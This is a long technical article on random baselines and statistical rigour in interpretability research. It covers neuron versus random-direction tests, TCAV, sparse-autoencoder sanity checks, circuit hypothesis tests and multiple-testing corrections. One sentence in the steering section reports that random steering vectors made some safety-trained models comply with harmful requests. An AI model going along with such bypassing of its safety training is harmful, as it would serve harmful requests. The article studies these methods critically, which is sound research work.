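Each neuron defines a direction in activation space, along which only that neuron's activation changes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) questioned whether these directions are more meaningful than random ones. Researchers at the time interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an image classifier. The top images for a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a single neuron. For example, one neuron responded to "upper round" strokes and one random direction to "lower left" loops. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

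The evidence was a visual comparison of a few rows of images, without counts or independent raters. Random directions can also pass this comparison easily. A trained digit classifier produces similar activations for different pictures of a 2, so if one picture of a 2 scores high along some direction, others probably will too. The highest-scoring images will then look alike for almost any direction.

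In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgment with a count. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in more detail.

1. Collect images in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts, such as "cat", "leg" or "striped". There are 1,197 concepts in total.
2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and mark those positions.
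3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept by the area that is either marked or labelled. This is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
4. Call the unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
5. Count how many different concepts the layer's units detect.

The layer's activations are compared with a random rotation of them. A linear classifier would do equally well on the rotated layer, but each rotated unit is a random mixture of the original ones. If most directions were interpretable, the rotation would hardly change the number of detected concepts. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a random rotation reduced that number by 80%, so interpretability was mostly a property of the original units.

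The comparison is well matched. Each rotated unit has its own threshold, set so that it is active at 0.5% of positions, like the original units. Each is also paired with its best match among all 1,197 concepts, so the rotated units have the same opportunity for lucky matches. A plausible reason for the result is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so training can treat neurons differently from other directions. The residual stream of a transformer has no such function acting on its individual coordinates, which is one reason the finding may not extend to it.

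### The neuron dispute in 2026

The same question arose about the MLP neurons of language models in October 2026, when Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had been wrong to abandon neurons for SAE features. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and the essay acknowledges that it depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. It would show that neurons are special only if the same audit gave a much lower figure for random directions. Szegedy and colleagues' experience suggests that people can find a common theme in the top examples for many directions.

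The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), includes random-direction baselines, but its main results rest on other comparisons. A judge model given a neuron's description can tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9% compared with the intact model. Random directions would be a weak baseline for this second measure, because a rotation turns a few strong activations into many moderate ones.

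SAEs are a harder comparison, because researchers train them to use few features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models of different sizes by measuring how many neurons per token each needs to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore use a smaller share of its neurons and still be harder to interpret.

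In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them, by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. That rate alone is a poor way to tell neurons from random directions, because a random direction may add no recognizable concept, and then it would also rarely add two. The share of directions that add exactly one concept would be more informative.

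In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compare neurons with methods that people might use instead. Their selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. These results are good evidence that neurons are useful, but they don't show whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions. The rotation experiment in AlexNet is the clearest test of that question described here.

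### Random concepts

In 2018, Kim and colleagues built random comparisons into TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"). This method tests whether a network uses a concept that a person chooses, such as whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras. The researcher collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The *concept activation vector* is the direction from the random pictures to the stripes in activation space. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra".

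A single random direction can score close to 0 or 1. If the network treats all zebra pictures similarly, a direction that raises the network's zebra output for one of them will raise it for most. A score of 0.9 for stripes therefore means little on its own. Kim and colleagues train the stripes vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different sets of random pictures. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, which is what a meaningless direction might be expected to score. Researchers can also train vectors to separate one set of random pictures from another and compare the scores of these "random concepts" with those for stripes.

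The t-test's p-value depends on the number of training runs, which the researcher chooses. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 runs the p-value is about 0.4, and with 500 runs it is about 0.00001, although every run uses the same pictures of stripes. More runs give a more precise average for these pictures, but no more evidence about stripes in general. Ranking the average score for stripes among those of 99 random concepts avoids this problem, because more runs cannot push that p-value below 0.01.

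### Random vectors in steering experiments

Steering experiments need random vectors as controls because any large enough vector disturbs a model. *The Rogue Scalpel*, a 2025 paper, reported that random steering vectors made some safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. A researcher who claims to have found a "compliance direction" should therefore compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same norm, as well as with the unsteered model.

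In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a short project on the model Gemma-2-2B, steering with selected neurons raised the target's logit (the score from which the model computes a token's probability) by 11.06, while the random controls raised it by 0.05. A difference this large rules out the possibility that any intervention would have worked. But the neurons were selected for their large influence on the output, so they were almost bound to beat random ones. A closer control would be to steer with the neurons found to be most influential on unrelated prompts.

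### Geometry that random vectors share

Random vectors can also reproduce a finding about how directions are arranged. Park and colleagues reported that language models represent hierarchies of concepts geometrically. For example, the direction for "animal" was perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals, and the members of a category formed the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. The 2024 post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis on data that should not have had this structure. Categories of randomly chosen words also formed simplices, and replacing the model's word vectors with random vectors gave similar results.

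In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are usually almost at right angles. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For two uniform random directions in 2,000 dimensions, it has a standard deviation of about 1/√2000, or 0.022, so about 95% of such pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. Simplices are even easier to get by chance. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and random points in 2,000 dimensions practically never do.

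The same calculation matters when researchers check whether two SAEs have learned the same features. A common measure takes each feature in one SAE, finds the most similar feature in the other, and averages these maximum similarities. With thousands of candidates, the highest similarity is well above zero even for random dictionaries. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an agreement of 0.73 between SAEs trained on a small transformer with 128 dimensions. This is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, so random dictionaries of that size have an agreement of about 0.30.

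The comparison also showed that the SAEs needed much more training after their reconstruction stopped improving, which happened by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), because their agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds the same pattern in short training runs, and reports every stability score alongside a random dictionary's score. But a dictionary of uniform random directions may be too easy to beat. Two SAEs trained on the same activations will both favour directions in which those activations vary, so they could agree more than uniform random dictionaries do without having found the same features.

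### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues randomize part of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues randomized the transformer. An SAE has an *encoder*, which computes how active each feature is, and a *decoder*, which holds each feature's direction. The study uses three baselines.

| Baseline | Random part | What training can still change |
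|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every feature's direction | The encoder, and so when each feature is active |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder weights | The directions and the activation thresholds |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting directions | The encoder, and the directions as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point |

Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran four standard evaluations. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts from a feature's description which passages activate the feature. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment. Chance is 0.5 for both the interpretability score and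 sparse probing. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still answering that Parisians speak French.

In the paper's summary, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The detailed results vary more between baselines.

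| Evaluation | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | not listed | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | not listed | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs, and the others are for BatchTopK SAEs. The number of active features per token also differs between some rows.

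The soft-frozen decoder did best, but training can make its directions much less random. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions at this layer, so a random direction usually has a cosine similarity within 0.04 of zero with any given concept. Training can move a direction from right angles with the concept to a similarity of 0.6, while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with the starting point, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The soft-frozen decoder's high scores therefore suggest that the evaluations don't require precise directions, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

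The strictly frozen baselines are better evidence on that point, and they did worse on reconstruction and causal editing. The sparse probing result is more worrying, because features with entirely random directions predicted concepts as well as ordinary features did. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary is enough to explain this. With 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance. But the frozen-decoder SAE's encoder was trained, so it may also have learned when concepts occur.

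Most comparisons across sparsity levels used only one random seed per SAE. At 160 active features per token, there were three seeds for every score except interpretability, which came from a single run. With three ordinary and three frozen SAEs, a permutation test could not give a one-sided p-value below 1/20. A study this small can show that frozen SAEs score surprisingly high, but not that they score the same as ordinary SAEs.

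Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with random weights. They counted a feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features (BatchTopK found 3). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A random dictionary of this size would recover none, because its typical best match would be only about 0.35. The SAEs therefore learned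 something in this second setting, but the variance they explained gave little indication of how much.

The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general. They propose that a new SAE design should clearly beat the frozen baselines before anyone treats its scores as evidence that it has found real features.

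### Tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied five tests to six published circuits. They treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs. Its edges are the connections between these nodes, and a circuit is a set of edges. To run a circuit alone, they replace the values on all other edges with zeros or with values from an altered prompt. For example, the altered version of "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" has 1901 in place of 1973, so it no longer rules out most of the possible endings.

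The six circuits carry out these tasks:

- reversing a short sequence, in a transformer compiled from a hand-written program (Tracr-R)
- computing the share of x's in a sequence, in another compiled transformer (Tracr-P)
- completing a repeated sequence, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", in a two-layer transformer (induction)
- naming the recipient in a sentence about giving, in GPT-2 small (indirect object identification, or IOI)
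- choosing an end year later than the start year, in GPT-2 small (greater-than)
- predicting the next variable name in a description of a Python function, in a four-layer transformer (docstring).

The compiled transformers serve as a check on the tests, because their true circuits are known.

In three of the tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject. The *equivalence* test compares the circuit with the whole model on each input. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit does better than the model on 40% to 60% of inputs. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail. The test also doesn't work for a perfect circuit, which ties with the model on every input and so never does better. The compiled circuits tied in this way, but Shi and colleagues count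 them as passing.

The *independence* test removes the circuit from the model. If the circuit alone accounts for the model's performance on the task, the remaining network's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score. Shi and colleagues measure this relation with a statistic that can detect non-linear dependence, and shuffle the model's scores among the inputs to obtain a p-value. They do not add one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, which is how the greater-than circuit could get 0.000.

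The *minimality* test looks for unnecessary edges. For each edge in the circuit, the researchers measure how much the score changes when they remove it. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, which they assume is useless, then remove one of the new edges and measure that change. They repeat this comparison 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis is that the change from removing the circuit's own edge exceeds over 90% of the changes from removing random ones. The circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after a correction for the number of edges.

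| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit does better) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R | pass (always ties) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Tracr-P | pass (always ties) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail (0.03) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| IOI | fail (0.24) | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Greater-than | fail (0.07) | fail (0.000) | fail |
| Docstring | fail (0.10) | fail (0.01) | unclear |

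The paper is inconsistent about two of these points. According to the caption of its results table, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected, but the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669, so the ticks must mean that a circuit passed. The docstring circuit passes the minimality test in the main text and the table, but an appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal. According to the appendix, fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones.

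### Why passing these tests needs a power analysis

A circuit can pass these tests just because there are too few data. Suppose it does better than the model on 2 of 10 inputs. The equivalence test gives p = 0.18, so the circuit passes. If it does better on 20 of 100 inputs, the same proportion, p is below 0.0001 and it fails.

The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 sequences, so the test may have missed a real dependence. Even an ordinary correlation test with 40 observations would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real departures from the ideal.

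A power analysis would estimate how often the test detects a real departure from the claimed circuit. The researcher first decides what size of departure would matter, for example a circuit that lacks a tenth of its necessary edges. Compiled transformers are convenient here because their true circuits are known, so the researcher can delete edges and count how often the test detects the deletion. A pass is informative if the detection rate is 95%, but means very little if it is 20%.

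Another solution is to reverse the null hypothesis of the equivalence test. The researcher assumes that the circuit does better on less than 40% or more than 60% of inputs, and tries to reject that. The test is then harder to pass with a small dataset. Even a circuit that did better on exactly half the dataset would need about 75 inputs to pass at the 5% threshold.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

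In the other two tests, rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence for the circuit. The *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do. Shi and colleagues build a random circuit by following random paths from the input to the output until it has a chosen number of edges. The null hypothesis is that the claimed circuit beats at most 90% of such circuits. They draw 100 random circuits, so the claimed circuit has to beat at least 96 of them for p to fall below 0.05.

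This p-value differs from one based on rank. Suppose a circuit beats all 100 sampled random circuits. Under the null hypothesis that it beats at most 90% of all random circuits, the p-value is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. This doesn't mean that only one random circuit in 30,000 would do as well. Under the null hypothesis that the circuit is itself a random draw, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

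The size of the random circuits determines how hard the test is. The IOI and greater-than circuits did significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the docstring and induction circuits did significantly better than those containing 30%. Larger random circuits are more likely to contain the whole claimed circuit, in which case they should do about as well as it does. Shi and colleagues found roughly this pattern, and the induction circuit followed it more closely than the docstring circuit.

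The *partial necessity* test compares the damage from removing the claimed circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. This version of the test is easy to pass, since researchers had found the circuits by looking for important edges. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the induction, IOI and greater-than circuits passed and the docstring circuit failed.

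In the same test, removing the whole model surprisingly did less damage than removing only the circuit for IOI and greater-than. This happened when removed edges were given their values from an altered prompt, but not when they were set to zero. Replacing every value with its value from the altered prompt gives the model's normal output for that prompt. Replacing only some of them mixes two prompts, which can take the output further from the original. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

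A circuit can also beat random circuits while containing parts it does not need. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the published circuits, starting with those that mattered least. The greater-than circuit reproduced the model equally well after losing about half its edges, and the IOI circuit did so after losing about a fifth. Both full circuits had easily beaten much larger random circuits.

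Newer circuits, like those that Arora and colleagues trace, often consist of individual neurons, which makes random circuits harder to choose. Most neurons are nearly inactive on a given prompt, so removing 20 random ones will usually do nothing. A fairer comparison would use random neurons from the same layers as the circuit's neurons and with similar activity on the prompt. Arora and colleagues' comparison with SAE features tests which units give the smaller circuit for the same accuracy, but the smaller circuit could still contain many unnecessary neurons.

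## Testing thousands of neurons or features at once

Most of the tests so far have concerned a single neuron, probe or circuit. But researchers often compare every neuron in a layer, or every feature of an SAE, with the same labels, and some neurons or features will match the labels by chance.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon to show how running many tests can produce false positives. A brain scanner measures activity in small cubes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel separately. The team tested 8,064 voxels, and 16 differed at p < 0.001 between the periods when the salmon was shown photographs and the rest periods. About eight would pass by chance if there were no real differences, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels have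 similar signals. After the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

The study's point was that researchers should make the correction, though people often cite it as evidence that brain imaging is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) attribute this confusion to the study's only figure, which shows the salmon results only before the correction. They scanned another dead salmon and again found active clusters that disappeared with the correction.

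*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a close counterpart in a randomly initialized BERT. It tested the principal components of each layer's activations (the directions along which they vary most) one by one, deliberately without correcting for multiple tests. It found weak correlations with sentiment, which it acknowledges would probably not survive a correction.

With many more sentences, though, some neurons in a random network might pass the corrected test, because their activations can have a weak but real relation to sentiment. Correcting for the number of tests removes only chance matches, so it does not replace the comparison with random networks.

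### Two error rates

Suppose a researcher tests each of an SAE's 32,768 features at a threshold of 0.05, and none of them is related to the labels. The expected number of false positives is 32,768 × 0.05, or about 1,638. Correlations between features do not change this average, but they make the number vary more from one experiment to the next.

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests that a researcher corrects together, called a family. With independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real effects, this probability exceeds 50% with 14 tests. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries, where the share counts as zero if there are no discoveries. If no feature has a real effect, every discovery is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise, controlling the FDR is less strict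 than controlling the familywise error rate.

A low familywise error rate matters when a single wrong feature would undermine the conclusion. Controlling the FDR makes more sense for a shortlist that the researcher will investigate further. An FDR of 10% is an average over repetitions of the experiment, so a particular list may contain a much larger share of false positives.

### Three corrections applied to one list

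When a researcher runs m tests and will accept a chance α of any false positive, the *Bonferroni* correction rejects every null hypothesis with a p-value of at most α/m. Each true null hypothesis then has at most an α/m chance of being rejected. The chance that at least one is rejected is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most α, however the tests depend on each other.

*Holm's* procedure also controls the familywise error rate.

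1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject the null hypotheses that came before it.

To see why this works, suppose that k of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, it has at least k tests left, so the threshold is at most α/k. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the k true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most α. Holm's procedure never rejects fewer null hypotheses than Bonferroni's.

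The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure controls the FDR.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × α/m.
3. Reject the null hypotheses at that rank and every rank before it.

Here are the thresholds for eight invented p-values, with α = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
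| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.00625 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.510 | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.00625 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Six of the p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni rejects one null hypothesis, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg five. The fourth p-value, 0.027, is above its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.025, but the procedure still rejects that null hypothesis because the fifth p-value is below its threshold.

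Papers often report *adjusted* p-values, which readers can compare directly with α. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which runs many permutation tests on each of several language models, gives the formula for Benjamini-Hochberg. The adjusted value at rank i is the smallest p × m/j over all ranks j ≥ i, where p is the p-value at rank j. For rank 4 above, 0.027 × 8/4 is 0.054, but 0.030 × 8/5 is 0.048, so the adjusted value is 0.048.

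*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that Benjamini-Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent. Tests on SAE features may not meet this condition. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of features active on each token, so when one feature becomes active, another must become inactive. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence, but for m tests it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for 32,768 features.

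### The cost in permutations

With 32,768 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. Since no permutation p-value can be below 1/(B + 1), the researcher needs at least 655,359 random labellings before any feature can pass. Even then, a feature passes only if its real statistic exceeds its statistic under every random labelling. Holm's first threshold is the same. Benjamini-Hochberg needs fewer labellings if many features have strong effects. For example, if 100 features have real statistics that exceed all their random ones, 6,553 labellings are enough.

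The researcher also needs at least eleven prompts of each kind. With only ten, there are too few possible labellings for any feature to pass the Bonferroni threshold, however strong its relation to the labels.

A t-test avoids the problem because it calculates small p-values from a formula. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used t-tests to look for SAE features that are more or less active when GPT-2 small fails to name the recipient in a sentence about giving. The model failed on 61 of 300 prompts, and 146 of 24,576 features were significant after Holm's correction. The formula assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed, which may be a poor approximation for such small p-values when a feature is zero on most prompts.

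A bigger problem than the formula was that the top feature, which was automatically labeled as being about cryptographic keys, was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which someone handed over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those prompts and on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature's contribution did not help, as accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature ranked first in only one of five sets of prompts generated with different random seeds.

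When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the prompts about keys, only 5 features passed. Part of that drop may be due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures were left, but many of the original 146 features probably responded to the same word, so they were not 146 separate discoveries about failure. A correction for multiple tests could not have detected this, because the relation between the word and failure was real.

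### The max-statistic test

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a permutation test in 1993 that needs far fewer shuffles.

1. Compute the test statistic for every feature with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and recompute every feature's statistic with the same shuffled labels.
3. Record only the largest of these statistics.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. For each feature, count the recorded maxima that are at least as large as its real statistic. Its adjusted p-value is (1 + this count)/(B + 1).

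With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 0.001, whether there are ten features or 32,768. No further correction is necessary.

Suppose no feature is related to the labels. The real labelling is then exchangeable with the shuffled ones, so the largest real statistic is exchangeable with the recorded maxima and has at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5%. If any feature passes, the one with the largest statistic does too, so the familywise error rate is at most 5%. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that recording the second-largest statistic would not work, because there could always be a larger one that the null distribution would not account for.

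The test also accounts for correlations between features. Each shuffle applies to all features at once, so near-duplicates get nearly the same statistic every time and add little to the maximum. Suppose the 32,768 features consist of 1,000 independent groups of exact duplicates. The best possible threshold for a single p-value is then 1 − 0.95^(1/1000), or about 0.00005, which is over 30 times the Bonferroni threshold. This follows from a formula in Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. They also prove that the Westfall–Young threshold approaches the best possible one as the number of tests grows, if correlations are confined to small groups of tests and real effects are rare.

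The proof that the test is valid assumed that no feature is related to the labels. If some are, the researcher also wants protection against false positives among the others, which statisticians call *strong control*. The test provides this if *subset pivotality* holds, meaning that the p-values of the unrelated features have the same joint distribution whether or not other features are related to the labels. Meinshausen and colleagues show that this condition holds in several standard settings where each p-value depends only on the labels and one feature's activations. It can fail if a feature's score depends on the other features, as a coefficient in a regression on all of them does.

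Brain-imaging researchers have used permutation tests in this way for decades, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is an introduction for them.

### A worked case: *Steering grids*

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used a max-statistic test on the model Qwen3-1.7B. They generated 100 answers to each of 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as a request for a recipe. They then compared the 1,633 introspective answers that contained words such as "philosophy" or "reality" with 1,994 practical answers.

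The test statistic for each of about 32,000 SAE features was its average activation in the first group minus its average in the second. The largest difference was 31.55. In 200 random regroupings of the answers, the largest difference averaged 1.43, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 3.34. No regrouping produced a difference of 31.55 or more, so the p-value is 1/201, just under 0.005.

Chance is clearly a poor explanation for a gap this large, but the p-value depends on treating the answers as exchangeable. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, and the two groups share no prompts, so the researchers should have shuffled the 40 prompts rather than the individual answers. In the worst case, where all answers to a prompt have the same activations, the random differences would be roughly ten times as large and the average maximum would be near 14. A difference of 31.55 would still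 be well above that average, but much less extreme.

We also learn little about the model from rejecting this null hypothesis. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the first group by the words in the answers and then averaged the activations over the same answers, so any feature that responds to "philosophy" will differ between the groups. At least one of 32,000 features would probably distinguish philosophical musings from instructions for changing a tyre. The paper's claims about what the features do are based on steering experiments instead.

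### Putting features on the same scale

The maximum of raw differences favours features with large activations. Suppose the differences have a standard error of 1.4 for 1,000 features and 0.014 for the other 31,768. If the features are independent and the differences roughly normal, the largest difference under the null hypothesis will nearly always come from the first 1,000, and the 5% threshold will be about 5.4. A feature in the second group with a difference of 0.14 would not pass, even though that is ten times its standard error.

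Dividing each difference by the feature's own standard error, recomputed for each shuffle, gives a threshold of about 4.7 standard errors for every feature. The feature with a difference of 0.14 now passes easily. A feature in the first group with a difference of 5.8 would pass the raw test but fail this one, because its difference is 4.1 standard errors from zero. Both tests control the familywise error rate, so the researcher has to choose between them before seeing the results. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) also divides each estimate by its own standard error.

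Another option is to convert each statistic to a permutation p-value and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle, but this needs many more shuffles. With 999 shuffles and 32,768 features, nearly every shuffle will be the most extreme one for some feature. The smallest p-value in each shuffle will then almost always be 0.001, so no feature can reach significance.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen rejected a different kind of standardization. They had ranked features by z-scores computed *across* features, which divide each difference by the standard deviation of all the features' differences. Every feature has the same divisor, so this does not put them on a common scale. Shuffling the labels shrinks both the differences and the divisor, so the largest z-score can be higher with shuffled labels than with real ones. For example, with invented numbers, a real maximum of 30 divided by 1 gives 30,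 but a shuffled maximum of 1.5 divided by 0.03 gives 50. They found this pattern in their own results and therefore tested the raw differences.

The two statistics also rank the features differently. The feature with the difference of 31.55 ranked 15th by the paper's combined z-score, while the top-ranked feature had a difference of 11.87.

### Knockoffs

*Model-X knockoffs* control the FDR differently, by comparing each feature with an artificial one. The procedure for a target FDR of q is as follows.

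1. Generate an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, from the activations alone, without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
2. Train one classifier to predict the labels from the features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff's coefficient.
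4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t)/(number with W ≥ t) is at most q, and select the features with W ≥ t.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be −0.2 as +0.2. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false discoveries.

The null hypothesis here, unlike in the previous tests, is that the feature carries no information about the label *beyond what the other features carry*. If two features are exact duplicates, the null hypothesis is true for both, even if each predicts the label well.

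*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 features that had the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review sentences, then tested which of them predict whether a review is positive. At a target FDR of 0.1, the procedure selected 129 features with a threshold of 0.158. The formula in step 4 implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

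Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined features carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim does not follow, because a feature may also miss the threshold if its effect is weak or if another feature carries the same information. The 383 unselected features had an average W of 0.011, and 203 of them had a positive W. If all 383 were noise, the average should have been slightly below zero, because the selection had already removed the highest values. Some of them probably carry information about sentiment. The experiment also provides no evidence about the 32,256 features that Enkhbayar left out at the start.

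The FDR guarantee requires knockoffs that follow the true distribution of the activations, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with a matching covariance. SAE features are often exactly zero, which almost never happens with draws from a normal distribution. The feature with the third-highest W, for example, was active on only 5.2% of sentences. Swapping it with its knockoff would change the joint distribution, so the real FDR could be higher or lower than 0.1. Enkhbayar could partly check this by shuffling the sentiment labels and repeating the procedure many times. Every selected feature would then be a false discovery, so at least 90% of the runs should select nothing.

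As evidence that the selected features are real, the paper reports that their average W is 5.40 times the average absolute W of the others, and that Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the within-group standard deviation) is 1.79. Both comparisons are circular because the features were selected by W. If all 512 values were random draws from a normal distribution, separating the top quarter from the rest would give a Cohen's d of about 2.5, higher than the reported value. The ratio of averages would be about 2, so 5.40 indicates an unusually long upper tail, but not how many of the selected features are real. The paper also reports a classification accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the training data.

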